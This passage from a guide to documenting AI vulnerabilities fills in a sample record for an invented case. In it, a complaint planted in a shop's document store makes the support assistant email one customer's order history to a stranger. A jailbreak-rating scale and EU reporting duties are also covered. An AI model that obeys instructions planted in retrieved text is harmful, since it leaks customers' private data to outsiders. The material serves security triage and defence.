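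Neither system is designed for jailbreaks that get a model to give harmful help without exposing anyone's data. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a separate scale that rates jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

### A completed record

A record should state whether anyone has exploited the flaw and whether it is in a product or in one organisation's own setup, because the answers can have legal consequences. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. According to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), the law covers products and not the way a company deploys an agent. The shop built its assistant for its own staff,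 so the 24-hour rule probably wouldn't apply to it, but a company that sold the same assistant should check whether the rule applies.

The record below is for the toaster leak. The test results are invented, like the shop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A planted complaint makes the support assistant email a customer's order history to a stranger |
| Location | The shop's own deployment; model version and connected servers attached |
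| Does the exploit need the model? | Yes, it followed a stranger's instruction |
| Way in | Public email address, then the document store |
| Sink | Mail tool, which accepts any address |
| Harm | One customer's order history left the company |
| Bad component on arrival? | No |
| Classes | Prompt injection, retrieval, tools, data leakage |
| Main label, by root cause | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
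| Other OWASP labels | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection; LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Technique | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| Weaknesses | CWE-1427 (prompt built from outside data); CWE-441 (confused deputy) |
| Success rate | 7 of 20 runs, with the original complaint and the same model version |
| CVSS 4.0 | 2.3 (low): AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N |
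| AIVSS 0.8 | 6.9 (medium): F = 6, T = 1, M = 1 |
| Exploited? | Yes |
| Priority | Repair today, because the leak can happen again whenever a customer writes about a toaster |
| Repair | Limit the mail and order tools to the customer in the open case; delete every copy of the complaint |
| Test of the repair | Send the mail tool a request with an outside address, without using the model, and confirm that it refuses; do the same for another customer's orders |
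| Remaining risk | Planted text can still trigger refunds of up to $200 each; the head of support owns this risk and will review it in 30 days |
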